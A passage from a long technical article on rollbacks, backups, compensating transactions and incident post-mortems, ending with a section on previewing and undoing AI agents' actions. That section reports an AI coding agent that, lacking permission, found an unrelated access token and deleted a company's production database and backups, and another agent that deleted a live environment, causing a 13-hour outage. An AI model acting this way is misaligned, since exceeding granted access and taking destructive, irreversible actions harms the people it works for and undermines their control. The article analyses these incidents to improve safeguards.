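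UpFuzz found its bugs in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS, five years after the first study. It stops the whole system for each upgrade, so it can't find faults that occur only when machines running the old and new versions exchange messages. Both tools mainly test upgrades, so a release that passes their tests still needs a rollback test.

### Testing the way back

AWS tests rollbacks in a copy of the production system while simulated customers create and read records. Engineers install the new version on about half the servers, then on the rest, and then return all of them to the old version in the same steps. Each stage lasts long enough for every function and scheduled job to run at least once.

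The test system has to resemble production in ways that are easy to overlook. One AWS team had only one test server for each service, so the old and new versions never ran together. Another had several but updated them all at once to save time, so the versions never ran together there either. In both cases, the tests passed but the change failed in production.

DynamoDB's engineers run upgrade and downgrade tests on each component before every deployment. They then roll the software back on purpose and test that it still works, because a system that has been upgraded and rolled back may differ from one that never changed. This has uncovered problems that would have made a real rollback difficult. However, the tests can only catch problems that their data triggers. If a shop's test orders are all from this year, the tests won't reveal that the new version damages orders from 2019.

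### Rolling back or rolling forward

When a release fails, engineers can *roll back* to the old version or *roll forward* by shipping a repair. The great advantage of rolling back is that they don't have to understand the fault first. It also restores a version that was working recently, whereas a repair written during an outage is a new release with very little testing. On 29 February 2012, a leap-day bug took Azure down. Zhang and colleagues report that an upgrade meant to fix it was incompatible with a network component and caused another three-hour outage.

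Rolling forward is better when the old version can't handle data created since the release. Teller describes a release that adds new payment types and turns out to have a bug. Some customers have already used the new payment types when the bug is discovered. If the team rolls back, those customers get errors when they try to use what they bought, because the old code doesn't recognize their payments. Changing or deleting the payment records to suit the old code would lose information.

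Even so, an imperfect rollback may do less harm than waiting for a repair. If a new version fails 20% of the shop's million requests an hour, 100,000 requests fail during a 30-minute rollback, compared with 600,000 during a three-hour repair. If 400 customers have used a new payment type that the old code can't read, the shop could roll back, apologize to them and then ship a repair for their orders. This works only if the old code reports an error on those payments. If it would overwrite or delete the records, the shop should switch off the faulty feature and roll forward.

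Deciding whether to roll back is harder when doing so would reopen a security hole. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* warns that if a company ships patches and application changes together, a fault in one forces it to revert them all. The old version may also be more dangerous than it was before the patch was published, since attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes.

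If the shop's patched release fails 2% of requests, the shop should probably keep it and fix the failures quickly, because most customers can try again but stolen card details can't be taken back. If the release fails every request, the shop may have to roll back and use a firewall rule to block attacks on the security flaw until the release is fixed. It could avoid this choice by preparing a copy of the old version with only the security patch added. AWS reduces the problem by deploying operating-system patches separately from application code, so it can roll back either one alone.

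At AWS, an urgent fix still goes through all the usual deployment stages, but with shorter bake times. Very experienced engineers first review its urgency and risk. The team includes only the smallest change that will solve the problem, and people watch the deployment.

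## Data changes and deletions that reverting code cannot undo

Even a fast rollback leaves bad data behind. Suppose the online shop releases a job that rounds its prices to the nearest ten cents. Between 14:00 and 16:00, a bug makes the job give each of 3,000 products the price of the next one in the list. An $80 coat now sells for $8. Someone notices at 16:00, and engineers roll back the job in five minutes, but the wrong prices remain.

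If a faulty pricing job sets a coat's price to $8 in an online shop, reverting the code leaves the price at $8, because the old version of the job has no record of the original price. The shop has to close the checkout or correct the prices first. By then it has taken 400 orders at wrong prices, charged the cards, emailed the invoices and handed 60 parcels to the courier.

| What remains | What the shop can do |
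|---|---|
| wrong prices on 3,000 products | restore them from a copy made before 14:00 |
| the day's sales report and the stock forecast | recompute them once the orders are right |
| card charges, invoices and unsent orders | compensate with refunds, credit notes or cancellations |
| confirmation emails, and shoppers who saw a wrong price and left | apologize |

The order of the work matters, since a sales report recomputed before the prices are corrected would be wrong again. Compensation also takes judgement. The shop can refund customers who paid too much, but it has to decide whether to cancel the orders for $8 coats or let customers keep the coats. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns a purchase. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on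 a mailing list. Whether to reverse those steps depends on the shop's policy, so software can't work out the answer from the data alone.

### Renaming a column by expand and contract

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by changing a database in small steps that still work with the old program. Suppose the shop wants to rename the column `price` to `price_with_tax`. One command can do this, but any server still running the old program would then query a column that no longer exists.

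The usual remedy is *expand and contract*, which resembles the two-phase deployment of a new message format. Barnett's *Backward compatible database changes* divides it into six steps.

| Step | Program reads | Program writes | Returning to the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new column | old | old | easy |
| 2. Write to both columns | old | both | easy |
| 3. Copy existing prices to the new column | old | both | easy |
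| 4. Read from the new column | new | both | easy, for the last time |
| 5. Stop writing to the old column | new | new | copy recent prices back first |
| 6. Delete the old column | new | new | recreate the column and fill it first |

Engineers can easily go back to the original program until the end of step 4, because the old column still holds every current price. Once step 5 begins, the first price change makes the old column out of date. Barnett writes that the pattern allows a rollback at any step, which is true of going back one release but not of going back to the start.

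Step 3 can go wrong if the copying script reads a price of $20, an employee changes it to $22 in both columns, and the script then writes $20 to the new column. To prevent this, the script should write only to rows where the new column is still empty. If the shop returns to the original program and tries again later, it must first empty the new column, because the prices there will be out of date.

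Even step 6 loses nothing in a rename, because the new column has the same values as the old one. But step 6 does lose information when the new column holds less than the old one. If the shop replaces customers' dates of birth with age groups, for example, nobody can work out the dates again after step 6. Barnett suggests waiting a few days before deleting the old column, and perhaps renaming or hiding it first. Any forgotten program that still uses it will then fail visibly while the data still exists.

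GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* describes how to delete a database column over three monthly releases. The first release makes the program ignore the column, the second deletes it, and the third removes the instruction to ignore it. These steps are necessary because running programs keep using the list of columns they loaded when they started. GitLab's engineers also write a reverse command for each deletion, but it only adds back an empty column.

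Teams often don't reach the contract phase, and Hodgson (2023) has seen several that never did. If the shop stopped before then, it would have two price columns indefinitely, and sooner or later somebody would update only one.

### Soft and delayed deletion

With *soft deletion*, a program marks a record as deleted and hides it, and a clean-up job destroys it later, for example after 30 days. Until then, removing the mark restores the record. With *delayed deletion*, a similar method for larger things such as a disk or a customer's whole account, the system schedules the destruction for a set time.

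Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of its book on reliability, makes soft deletion the first layer of defence, ahead of backups and regular checks of the data. Soft deletion marks data as deleted but waits before destroying it. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice a mistake. Google studied 19 of its data recoveries and found that the hardest involved slow corruption or deletion that engineers discovered weeks or months after releasing the bug.

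Soft deletion wouldn't have preserved the coat's earlier price, because the job overwrote the price instead of deleting it. The shop would have needed a history of earlier prices. Soft deletion also doesn't help when someone bypasses the program and deletes data directly from the database or disk.

### Backups and how to measure them

Companies set two targets for recovering from a backup. The *recovery point objective* (RPO) limits how much recent data they may lose, and the *recovery time objective* (RTO) limits how long the recovery may take. If a shop makes a backup at 01:00 every night and its disk fails at 16:00, it loses 15 hours of orders. To meet an RPO of one hour, it would have to back up its data at least hourly.

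*Point-in-time recovery* can reduce the loss to minutes or less. The shop keeps a full copy from 01:00 and a log of every change since. To recover, engineers load the copy and replay the log up to a moment they choose, such as 13:59, just before the faulty job started. Replaying a long log takes time, so recovery can be slow even when little data is lost.

A live second copy of the database is no substitute for a backup, since it repeats every change within seconds, including mistakes. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the data of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that copies in another region did not stop the deletion, and that the fund recovered using a backup it kept with a different company.

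Restoring a good backup can still be the wrong remedy. If the shop returned its whole database to 13:59, every price would be right again, but it would lose two hours of legitimate work, including customers' new addresses and records of stock that arrived at 15:00. The payment company would hold 400 charges for orders missing from the shop's database, and 60 parcels would be on their way to people with no purchase on file.

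Engineers should instead load the backup into a separate database and copy only the prices across. But if a manager deliberately put boots on sale at 15:30, the old price would overwrite the sale price. The repair script should therefore replace a price only if it still equals what the faulty job wrote, and leave the rest for a person to check. Google warns that merging restored data with current data makes recovery much more complicated, and the difficulty grows with the time since the fault.

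### When customers want their data destroyed

Every safeguard described so far keeps data that someone has asked to delete. Google holds that privacy requires destroying data within a reasonable time after a user deletes it. If the shop keeps soft-deleted accounts for 30 days and each backup for 30 days, a customer's details can remain for up to 60 days after she closes her account.

Restoring a backup can also bring back accounts that were deleted since the backup was made. The shop needs a separate list of deleted account numbers so that it can delete those accounts again after every restore.

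Keeping track of copies is harder in a large company. Arvind and Liu, in *Architecting a Centralized Platform for Data Deletion at Netflix*, explain that one record may sit in a main database, a search index, a cache and a backup store. Deleted data also sometimes returns. Netflix's Cassandra database records a deletion with a marker that later expires. In one incident, a misconfigured machine was out of service for more than 24 hours, missed the markers, and brought the deleted data back when it rejoined. Netflix now runs regular audits that look for data it should have deleted, check the results against current records and delete what remains.

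Automated deletion for privacy can also erase data that should be kept. According to Efficient Ops' *How Google Music Recovered 1.5 PB of Lost Data*, a Google system built to delete data for privacy reasons wrongly erased hundreds of thousands of music files in March 2012, and engineers had to turn to tape backups. Delaying final destruction by a few weeks seems a fair compromise for most data, provided that customers know about the delay and the company does destroy the data at the end.

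### Sagas and compensating actions

A *compensating action* offsets an earlier action that nobody can erase, as a refund offsets a charge. Planning such actions in advance comes from database research. A transaction that runs for hours keeps other users waiting for the records it has locked. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed breaking such a transaction into a *saga*, a sequence of short transactions that each take effect immediately. Programmers write a compensating transaction for each step that might need one.

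Call the steps T₁ to Tₙ and their compensations C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

- **T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ**, in which every step succeeds, or
- **T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁**, in which the saga stops after step j and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

Suppose the shop handles an order by creating a record and reserving the coat (T₁), charging the card (T₂) and booking a courier (T₃). If no courier is available, the shop refunds the card (C₂), then releases the coat and cancels the record (C₁). It undoes the steps in reverse because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. If the shop cancelled the record first, the refund might have no order to refer to.

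Compensation cancels the effect of a saga's own change without restoring the old values. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a saga reserves an airline seat and later has to cancel it. If the flight had 100 bookings, the saga raised the count to 101 and other customers then raised it to 103, cancelling the seat should leave 102. Writing back the original 100 would also erase the two later bookings, which is the same mistake as restoring the shop's whole database.

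Sagas give weaker guarantees than ordinary transactions. Other users can see intermediate results, so a shopper may find the last coat "sold out" and leave a minute before C₁ releases it. A compensating transaction can also fail. If it contains a bug, the system can neither finish the saga nor undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose either running a second version written differently or having a programmer repair it by hand. They admit that manual repair is inelegant but consider it practical.

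Some actions cannot be compensated for by a later one. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem, and stopping payment on a mistaken cheque, but they give no compensating action for a transaction that fires a missile.

Where compensation is hard, a saga can go forward instead, retrying each step until it succeeds. arc42's *Saga pattern* combines the two approaches around a *pivot*, the step after which the saga must run to the end. Designers can put steps that are easy to compensate before the pivot and steps that will eventually succeed after it. The shop would therefore reserve the coat and charge the card before sending the confirmation email, which it can't take back.

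### GitLab, January 2017

When GitLab accidentally deleted data from its main database, many of its other copies turned out to be useless. GitLab.com had a primary database server and a secondary one that copied it. On the evening of 31 January, heavy load stopped the copying. To restart it, engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory, but the copying tool then waited without showing any message. This was normal, though GitLab's instructions didn't mention it. At about 23:30 UTC, an engineer tried to empty the directory again but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, after it had removed about 300 GB.

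GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what the engineers found when they looked for a copy.

| Copy | Condition |
|---|---|
| secondary server | already emptied |
| daily backup in Amazon's cloud | missing, because the backup tool was for an older version of the database and had been failing |
| disk snapshots in Microsoft's cloud | never switched on for the database servers |
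| daily snapshot for the test system | almost 24 hours old |
| extra snapshot for a load test | about six hours old |

The failed backups had triggered warning emails, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups.

GitLab restored the database from the six-hour-old snapshot, which existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a test that day. Copying it took around 18 hours because the test system had cheap, slow disks. Before reopening the site, engineers raised the counters that number new records by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse the numbers of lost ones. GitLab permanently lost the database changes made after 17:20, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Users' code was stored separately and survived.

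GitLab put more effort into recovery than into blocking dangerous commands, since blocking them wouldn't protect it from a corrupted disk. Its recovery measures included hourly snapshots, automated restore tests and a named owner for data safety. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging a trial restore by whether the data is intact, how long the restore took and how much recent data is missing. GitLab's daily backup would have failed its first such test.

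### Atlassian, April 2022

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, needed up to two weeks to restore customer data it had deleted by mistake, even though it had good backups. It was trying to remove an old app from customers' sites, but the team that requested the removal supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app. The deletion API accepted either kind and gave no warning. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* adds that the script could either mark data for deletion, which was recoverable, or delete it permanently, and staff ran it in the permanent mode by mistake.

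Atlassian had reviewed and tested the script, then run it successfully in production on 30 sites (Atlassian, 2022). The list of those sites dated from before the misunderstanding and contained the right identifiers, so the trial could not have caught the wrong ones in the next list. Trying the script on the first few entries of that list would probably have limited the deletion to those sites.

On 5 April the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard process. The first customer complained after eight minutes, by which time the script would have deleted about 300 sites if it ran at a steady pace. Many customers couldn't report the problem because the support form required the address of a working site.

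Atlassian could restore any database to an earlier point in time, but each one also held the data of customers whose sites were still running, so engineers had to extract the deleted customers' data piece by piece. Their original method created a new site for each deleted one and took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. Because the new sites had new identifiers, the engineers also had to correct every record that contained an old one. At that rate the work would have taken three weeks. After four days they proposed reusing the old identifiers, which removed more than half the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours.

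Most customers lost no more than five minutes of data, so Atlassian met its one-hour recovery point objective, but it badly missed its recovery time objective. It promised to allow only soft deletion of customer data, with a tested way to reverse it. By November it had reduced the number of services that could delete sites and was preparing a delay before site deletions took effect, according to Atlassian's *PIR update November 2022* (2022).

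### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. It kept its database on a *volume*, a rented disk, at the hosting company Railway. In April 2026 an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that volume. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request deleted both the volume and all the backups kept with it.

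gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) retells Crane's account. The agent was working in a test environment when it met a problem with its login details, and it decided to solve this by deleting a volume. It lacked permission, so it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

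Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. The company knew about the difference. Earlier that month, another customer had asked for help with a volume deleted through the API, and a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

PocketOS was more fortunate, because Railway recovered its database after an outage of more than 30 hours. During the outage, rental firms pieced their bookings together from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Particle News' *AI agent wipes PocketOS database and backups in 9 seconds*. In Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster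 backups" for every customer at another location, in case a data centre fails.

The two accounts of the backups are compatible because Crane could see only what the dashboard showed. Abdelwahab doesn't state which copy Railway used. Particle News' *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe* names the off-site disaster backups, which is the most likely explanation. Either way, PocketOS had no reliable copy of its own and, under the documented rules, no reason to expect its data back.

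Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delays the deletion of backups. Two days is short for a small firm, because if an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the deletion becomes permanent at six on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. The delay also doesn't cover data deleted inside a volume. Another Railway customer later lost business records to a command that deleted tables inside the database. A reply to docrocket-mad in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* pointed out that this case was very different from PocketOS. The volume still existed without the tables, so Railway had no volume deletion to undo.

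## What post-mortems show about rollbacks that fail

A rollback can fail even when the data is intact. The old version may have become dangerous, engineers may be unable to reach the servers, or the procedure may not work because nobody has tested it. Post-mortems describe such failures one at a time, and a few studies count how often a rollback ended an incident.

### How often a rollback ends an incident

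*How to Fight Production Incidents* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, examines 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams. Rollback was the most common repair, according to Satarin (2023), whose slides summarize the study. Engineers ended 22.4% of the incidents with a rollback and only 7.9% with a code fix, although code bugs caused 27%. Faulty configuration caused another 19 incidents, and engineers ended nine of those with a rollback and four by correcting the configuration. Rolling back was significantly faster than repairing code or configuration by hand. In about 30% of all incidents, poor documentation or slow manual steps delayed the repair after engineers had found the cause.

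*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found a lower share, 15.2%, in serious incidents at Microsoft up to February 2024. Part of the reason may be that the largest single cause was infrastructure problems, such as worn-out processors, which installing an older program doesn't repair.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. In 48% of them, engineers only watched until the problem went away. In 28%, they made a "hotfix", a manual change to code or configuration. The study has no separate category for rollbacks, so it probably counts any rollbacks as hotfixes. Hotfixes took longer than any other repair because engineers had to validate them. A quarter of the incidents in April 2025 lasted more than about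 32 hours, and a quarter of those in May lasted more than about 49.

Sillito and Kutomi (2020), in *Failures and Fixes*, studied 30 incidents at various companies, half from interviews with engineers and half from public reports. Engineers used a rollback in five of them, and the rollback alone fixed only one. In the others, they also had to delete logs that had filled the disks, clear caches, add capacity or switch features back on. Four of the five repairs took hours and one took minutes.

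| Incidents studied | Rollback | Manual change to code or configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams, 152 incidents | 22.4% | 21.1% |
| Microsoft's generative AI services, June 2020 to February 2024 | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Microsoft's service for running AI models, 156 incidents, April to June 2025 | not counted separately | 28.2% |
| Various companies, 30 incidents | 17% | 27% |

These figures show how often a rollback ended an incident, but not how often one failed. Individual post-mortems are better evidence of why rollbacks fail.

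### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a faulty deployment, and a rollback made the fault worse (US Securities and Exchange Commission, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 2013).

Knight's order router, SMARS, filled customers' "parent" orders by sending smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop at that point.

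In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's feature flag. If an order arrived with the flag set to "yes", a server with the new code would run the new function, but a server with the old code would run Power Peg.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the work. This staged rollout couldn't reveal the mistake because the exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August.

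At about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for shares that customers had already received. Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading, and in one attempt to fix it they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers started running Power Peg too.

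The old version had been harmless a week earlier because no orders used the flag. By 1 August, orders did use it, which made the same code dangerous. To roll back safely, Knight would first have had to stop those orders.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of the fault. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

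The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded that limit. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted almost immediately. Senior staff could see the positions growing, but the account also held trades from other systems, so they couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted trades came from.

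The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the deployment could have prevented the loss. It also found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted customers' trading, but it would have been safe even if nobody understood the fault.

### Reverting the wrong change

Knight's technicians removed the newest code, which is usually a good first guess. Comparing the servers would have pointed to the faulty one, since seven were sending a normal number of orders and the eighth was sending far too many. But Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

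Engineers sometimes roll back a release that has done no harm. *Backstitch* (2026), a paper on tracing requests through large systems, describes a rollout on 11 June 2026 that a service's owner rolled back after the service's reported latency rose by about 300%. The service was as fast as before, but the release included a new version of a tracing library that timed its own periodic calls and recorded them as incoming requests. Checking test environments would have helped, because they were reporting the same measurements without serving any traffic.

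The opposite mistake is to leave the harmful change in place. In one of Sillito and Kutomi's incidents, engineers noticed a configuration change that coincided with the failure but didn't understand it, so they investigated other things. A second team identified it as the cause hours later. In another incident, a server program was leaking memory. The engineers noticed that the timing closely matched a recent configuration change, but they couldn't see how the change would cause a leak and spent several hours analysing memory instead. The change had set a time limit too high, which triggered an older bug. The leak occurred only when both faults were present, so reversing the setting would probably have stopped it.

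Cloudflare's engineers also lost time in November 2025, when they suspected an attack before they found the faulty bot file. These cases support rolling back a suspicious change before understanding it, provided the old version is safe. A release delayed by an unnecessary rollback is usually less harmful than an outage prolonged by hours of investigation.

A rollback is itself a change to production, and Hochstein suspects that many major incidents are caused partly by manual repairs of minor ones. Knight's rollback fits this pattern, except that its incident was already serious before the rollback.

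### Rollbacks that nobody has tested

GitLab did not discover that its backups had been failing until it needed one. Another company in Sillito and Kutomi's study changed its database setup, and the new setup couldn't handle the daily peak. Misconfigured settings in its alerting tool delayed the warning by four hours. The engineers then found that a process they had planned to use in the repair worked well only when the service was online. They had to reverse the change in several steps and add capacity.

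An untested rollback can also appear to succeed. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, describe two ways this happens:

- The deployment tool puts a new version into service and then crashes while measuring its health, perhaps because a timestamp lacks a time zone. The tool records the deployment as failed, but the new version is still running.
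- The command that should restore the old version fails, but the tool records "rolled back" anyway.

The remedy is for the tool to save the information it needs to restore the old version before it changes anything. If something goes wrong, the tool attempts the rollback before it records the outcome. It writes "rolled back" only if the attempt succeeded, and otherwise writes "failed" so that someone knows to check.

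Qin and colleagues deliberately caused 1,200 failures, half with this design and half with a more conventional one. The record matched the running version in all 600 trials with their design, compared with 200 of 600 with the conventional one. The researchers chose the 12 points at which to cause failures, so these results don't show how often real records are wrong. Their design also has a gap, because the computer could crash after the rollback but before the tool writes the record.

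Knight had a similar problem, since its staff believed that all eight servers had the new code. A team can avoid this by checking what each server is running instead of trusting the deployment record.

### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that it had accidentally disconnected its *backbone*, the network of fibre-optic cables that links its data centres around the world.

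Facebook's engineers often take part of its backbone network out of service to repair a cable or update a router. During one such job, someone ran a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity. Instead, it shut down every connection in the backbone. A tool that audits such commands should have blocked this one, but it had a bug.

The failure then spread to DNS. Facebook's DNS servers are in smaller facilities and announce their addresses to the rest of the internet. If a server can't reach the data centres, it withdraws its announcement, because its own network connection is probably faulty. This works well when one facility has a problem and the others can take over. With the backbone down, none of the servers could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew their announcements. They were still running, but nobody outside Facebook's network could find them.

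Facebook's engineers had to reverse the effect of one command, but they had lost the usual ways of doing so:

1. They couldn't connect to the data centres over the normal network.
2. The *out-of-band* network, a separate route for managing equipment when the main one fails, was down as well.
3. Many of their internal tools for investigating outages needed DNS.

Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres. This took time because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes* reports that an employee told NBC everyone was "just sort of standing around" and couldn't open outside companies' tools either. The engineers could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only once they had secure access on site.

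Facebook considers slower recovery from a rare outage an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. That is reasonable for locked buildings and hardened routers, but it doesn't justify an emergency network that fails together with the main one. Facebook didn't explain why both networks failed.

### Emergency access at Cloudflare

Cloudflare had a similar weakness because its staff reach internal systems through the company's own security products. If an outage took down the whole network, engineers could lose the tools they needed to repair it. Cloudflare had emergency access, which it calls "break glass", but only for a few people and a limited set of tools.

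After its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare reviewed which tools engineers need to monitor, debug and change production. It built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies. Small teams practised first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people joined an engineering-wide drill.

A drill of this size can reveal problems that a small team would miss, such as an expired password or instructions stored on a system that is down. Cloudflare has not published how many people got in or how long it took them, so outsiders can't judge how well the new access works. Each backup route is also another way in for an attacker. A company can reduce that risk by making emergency access expire after a few hours and alerting the security team whenever someone uses it.

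### Letting users back in

After Facebook restored its backbone, it couldn't turn everything back on at once. Some data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed caches and caused new crashes.

Facebook had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never simulated the loss of the backbone, but engineers had learned from the drills to increase the load carefully, and the services came back without another systemwide failure. In June 2025, Google had no such control over restarting servers, and the servers overloaded a database in Iowa.

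An empty cache is one reason for caution. Suppose the online shop's cache normally answers 90% of product lookups and the database answers the other 10%. If the outage empties the cache, the database receives all the lookups, ten times its usual load. If it can handle only twice its usual load, the shop can admit about 20% of its customers at first, and more as the cache fills. Hochstein worries about overloaded databases more than any other kind of overload, because they are difficult to recover and the cause of the slowness can be hard to find.

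Some services stay broken after the original fault is gone. In one incident that Sillito and Kutomi studied, engineers restored a failed network connection, but several services didn't return to normal until someone restarted them.

### What public reports leave out

Public post-mortems overrepresent failed rollbacks. If engineers roll back a canary after five minutes, few customers notice and the company has little reason to publish anything. Suppose a company makes 200 rollbacks in a year and ten fail. If it publishes reports on eight of the failures and two of the successes, 80% of the rollbacks in its reports will be failures, compared with 5% of all its rollbacks.

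Post-mortems do include successful rollbacks when the fault was large enough. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Google's report on a configuration change that delayed Gmail messages worldwide in April 2022. Engineers reversed the change, and Gmail recovered within 65 minutes.

Many other reports contain too little to learn from. Tran and colleagues collected 950 public reports from five cloud services after discarding many that gave no cause or repair. They excluded three other companies whose reports lacked detail, and AWS because it had published only 17 reports, although these were thorough. Atlassian supplied 429 of the 950, which reflects how much it publishes and doesn't mean it has the most outages. Sillito and Kutomi skimmed 584 reports to find 15 with enough detail about how engineers detected and investigated the problem.

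Studies of internal records have gaps too. Ghosh and colleagues left out about 35% of the Teams incidents, which would be roughly 82 in addition to the 152 they kept, because the post-mortems were incomplete. The true share of rollbacks could be anywhere from about 15%, if engineers rolled back none of the 82, to about 50%, if they rolled back all of them.

Companies also choose what to reveal. Facebook's first statement, quoted in Krebs on Security (2021), blamed configuration changes on its backbone routers. APNIC Labs called the statement "largely uninformative". The next day's post was much better, but Communications of the ACM points out that the exact command, the audit tool and its bug are still unknown. Facebook declined to add anything, so other companies can't check whether their audit tools have the same bug.

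A regulator can publish facts that a company might prefer to omit, such as Knight's 97 ignored emails. But the SEC wanted to establish which rules Knight had broken, so its order covers missing procedures in much more detail than why the technicians thought removing the new code would help. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### A checklist for testing an undo path

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested recovery procedure instead of an informal instruction to restore the old version. For a service like the shop's, a test could include these steps:

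1. List everything that has to go back together, including the program, settings, feature flags, traffic routing and database changes. Mark any step that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email, and add stricter checks before it.
2. Give the old version the requests it would receive today, with the flags set as they are now.
3. Let the new version write data in a realistic test system, then roll it back under peak load.
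4. Repeat the rollback without the company's usual network, DNS, chat and sign-in. Have someone who didn't write the instructions follow them.
5. Check which version each server is running and whether customers' requests succeed.
6. Start with empty caches and let traffic back in gradually.
7. Time the whole process. If it takes too long, prepare a quicker way to stop the harm, and decide who may use it without asking permission.
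8. Test again after any major change to the network, the sign-in system or the deployment tools.

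## Previewing, holding and undoing the actions of AI agents

Cost Explorer, an AWS service that shows customers their spending, broke down in one region in December 2025. The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about the cause.

The newspaper's account, as summarized by The Decoder, comes from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes. An *AI agent* is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the machines and settings that the service ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

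Amazon blames user error. It says a role (a set of permissions) was misconfigured, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. Amazon also says the newspaper's claim of a second such event is entirely false.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's statement doesn't mention what Kiro did, and Kiro could not have deleted anything without a role that allowed deletion. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but would probably have hesitated before deleting a live service to fix a problem in it. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervening and that the results were "entirely foreseeable".

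It is also unclear how often agents contribute to Amazon's outages. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents prepared for a meeting first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting. Amazon said only one of those incidents involved AI.

In December, the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon did not require peer review for production access until afterwards. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A plan-then-apply workflow could have shown someone the deletion before it happened, and a delay on deletions could have left time to cancel it. Railway introduced such a delay after an agent deleted PocketOS's database.

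### Rating actions by how well they can be undone

Nobody can carefully review every action of an agent that takes hundreds a day, so a company has to decide which ones need a person's approval. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose sorting actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example in the online shop | Suggested rule |
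|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing | look up an order | act |
| R1, restorable | putting back the exact earlier state | edit an unpublished product description | act, then notify someone |
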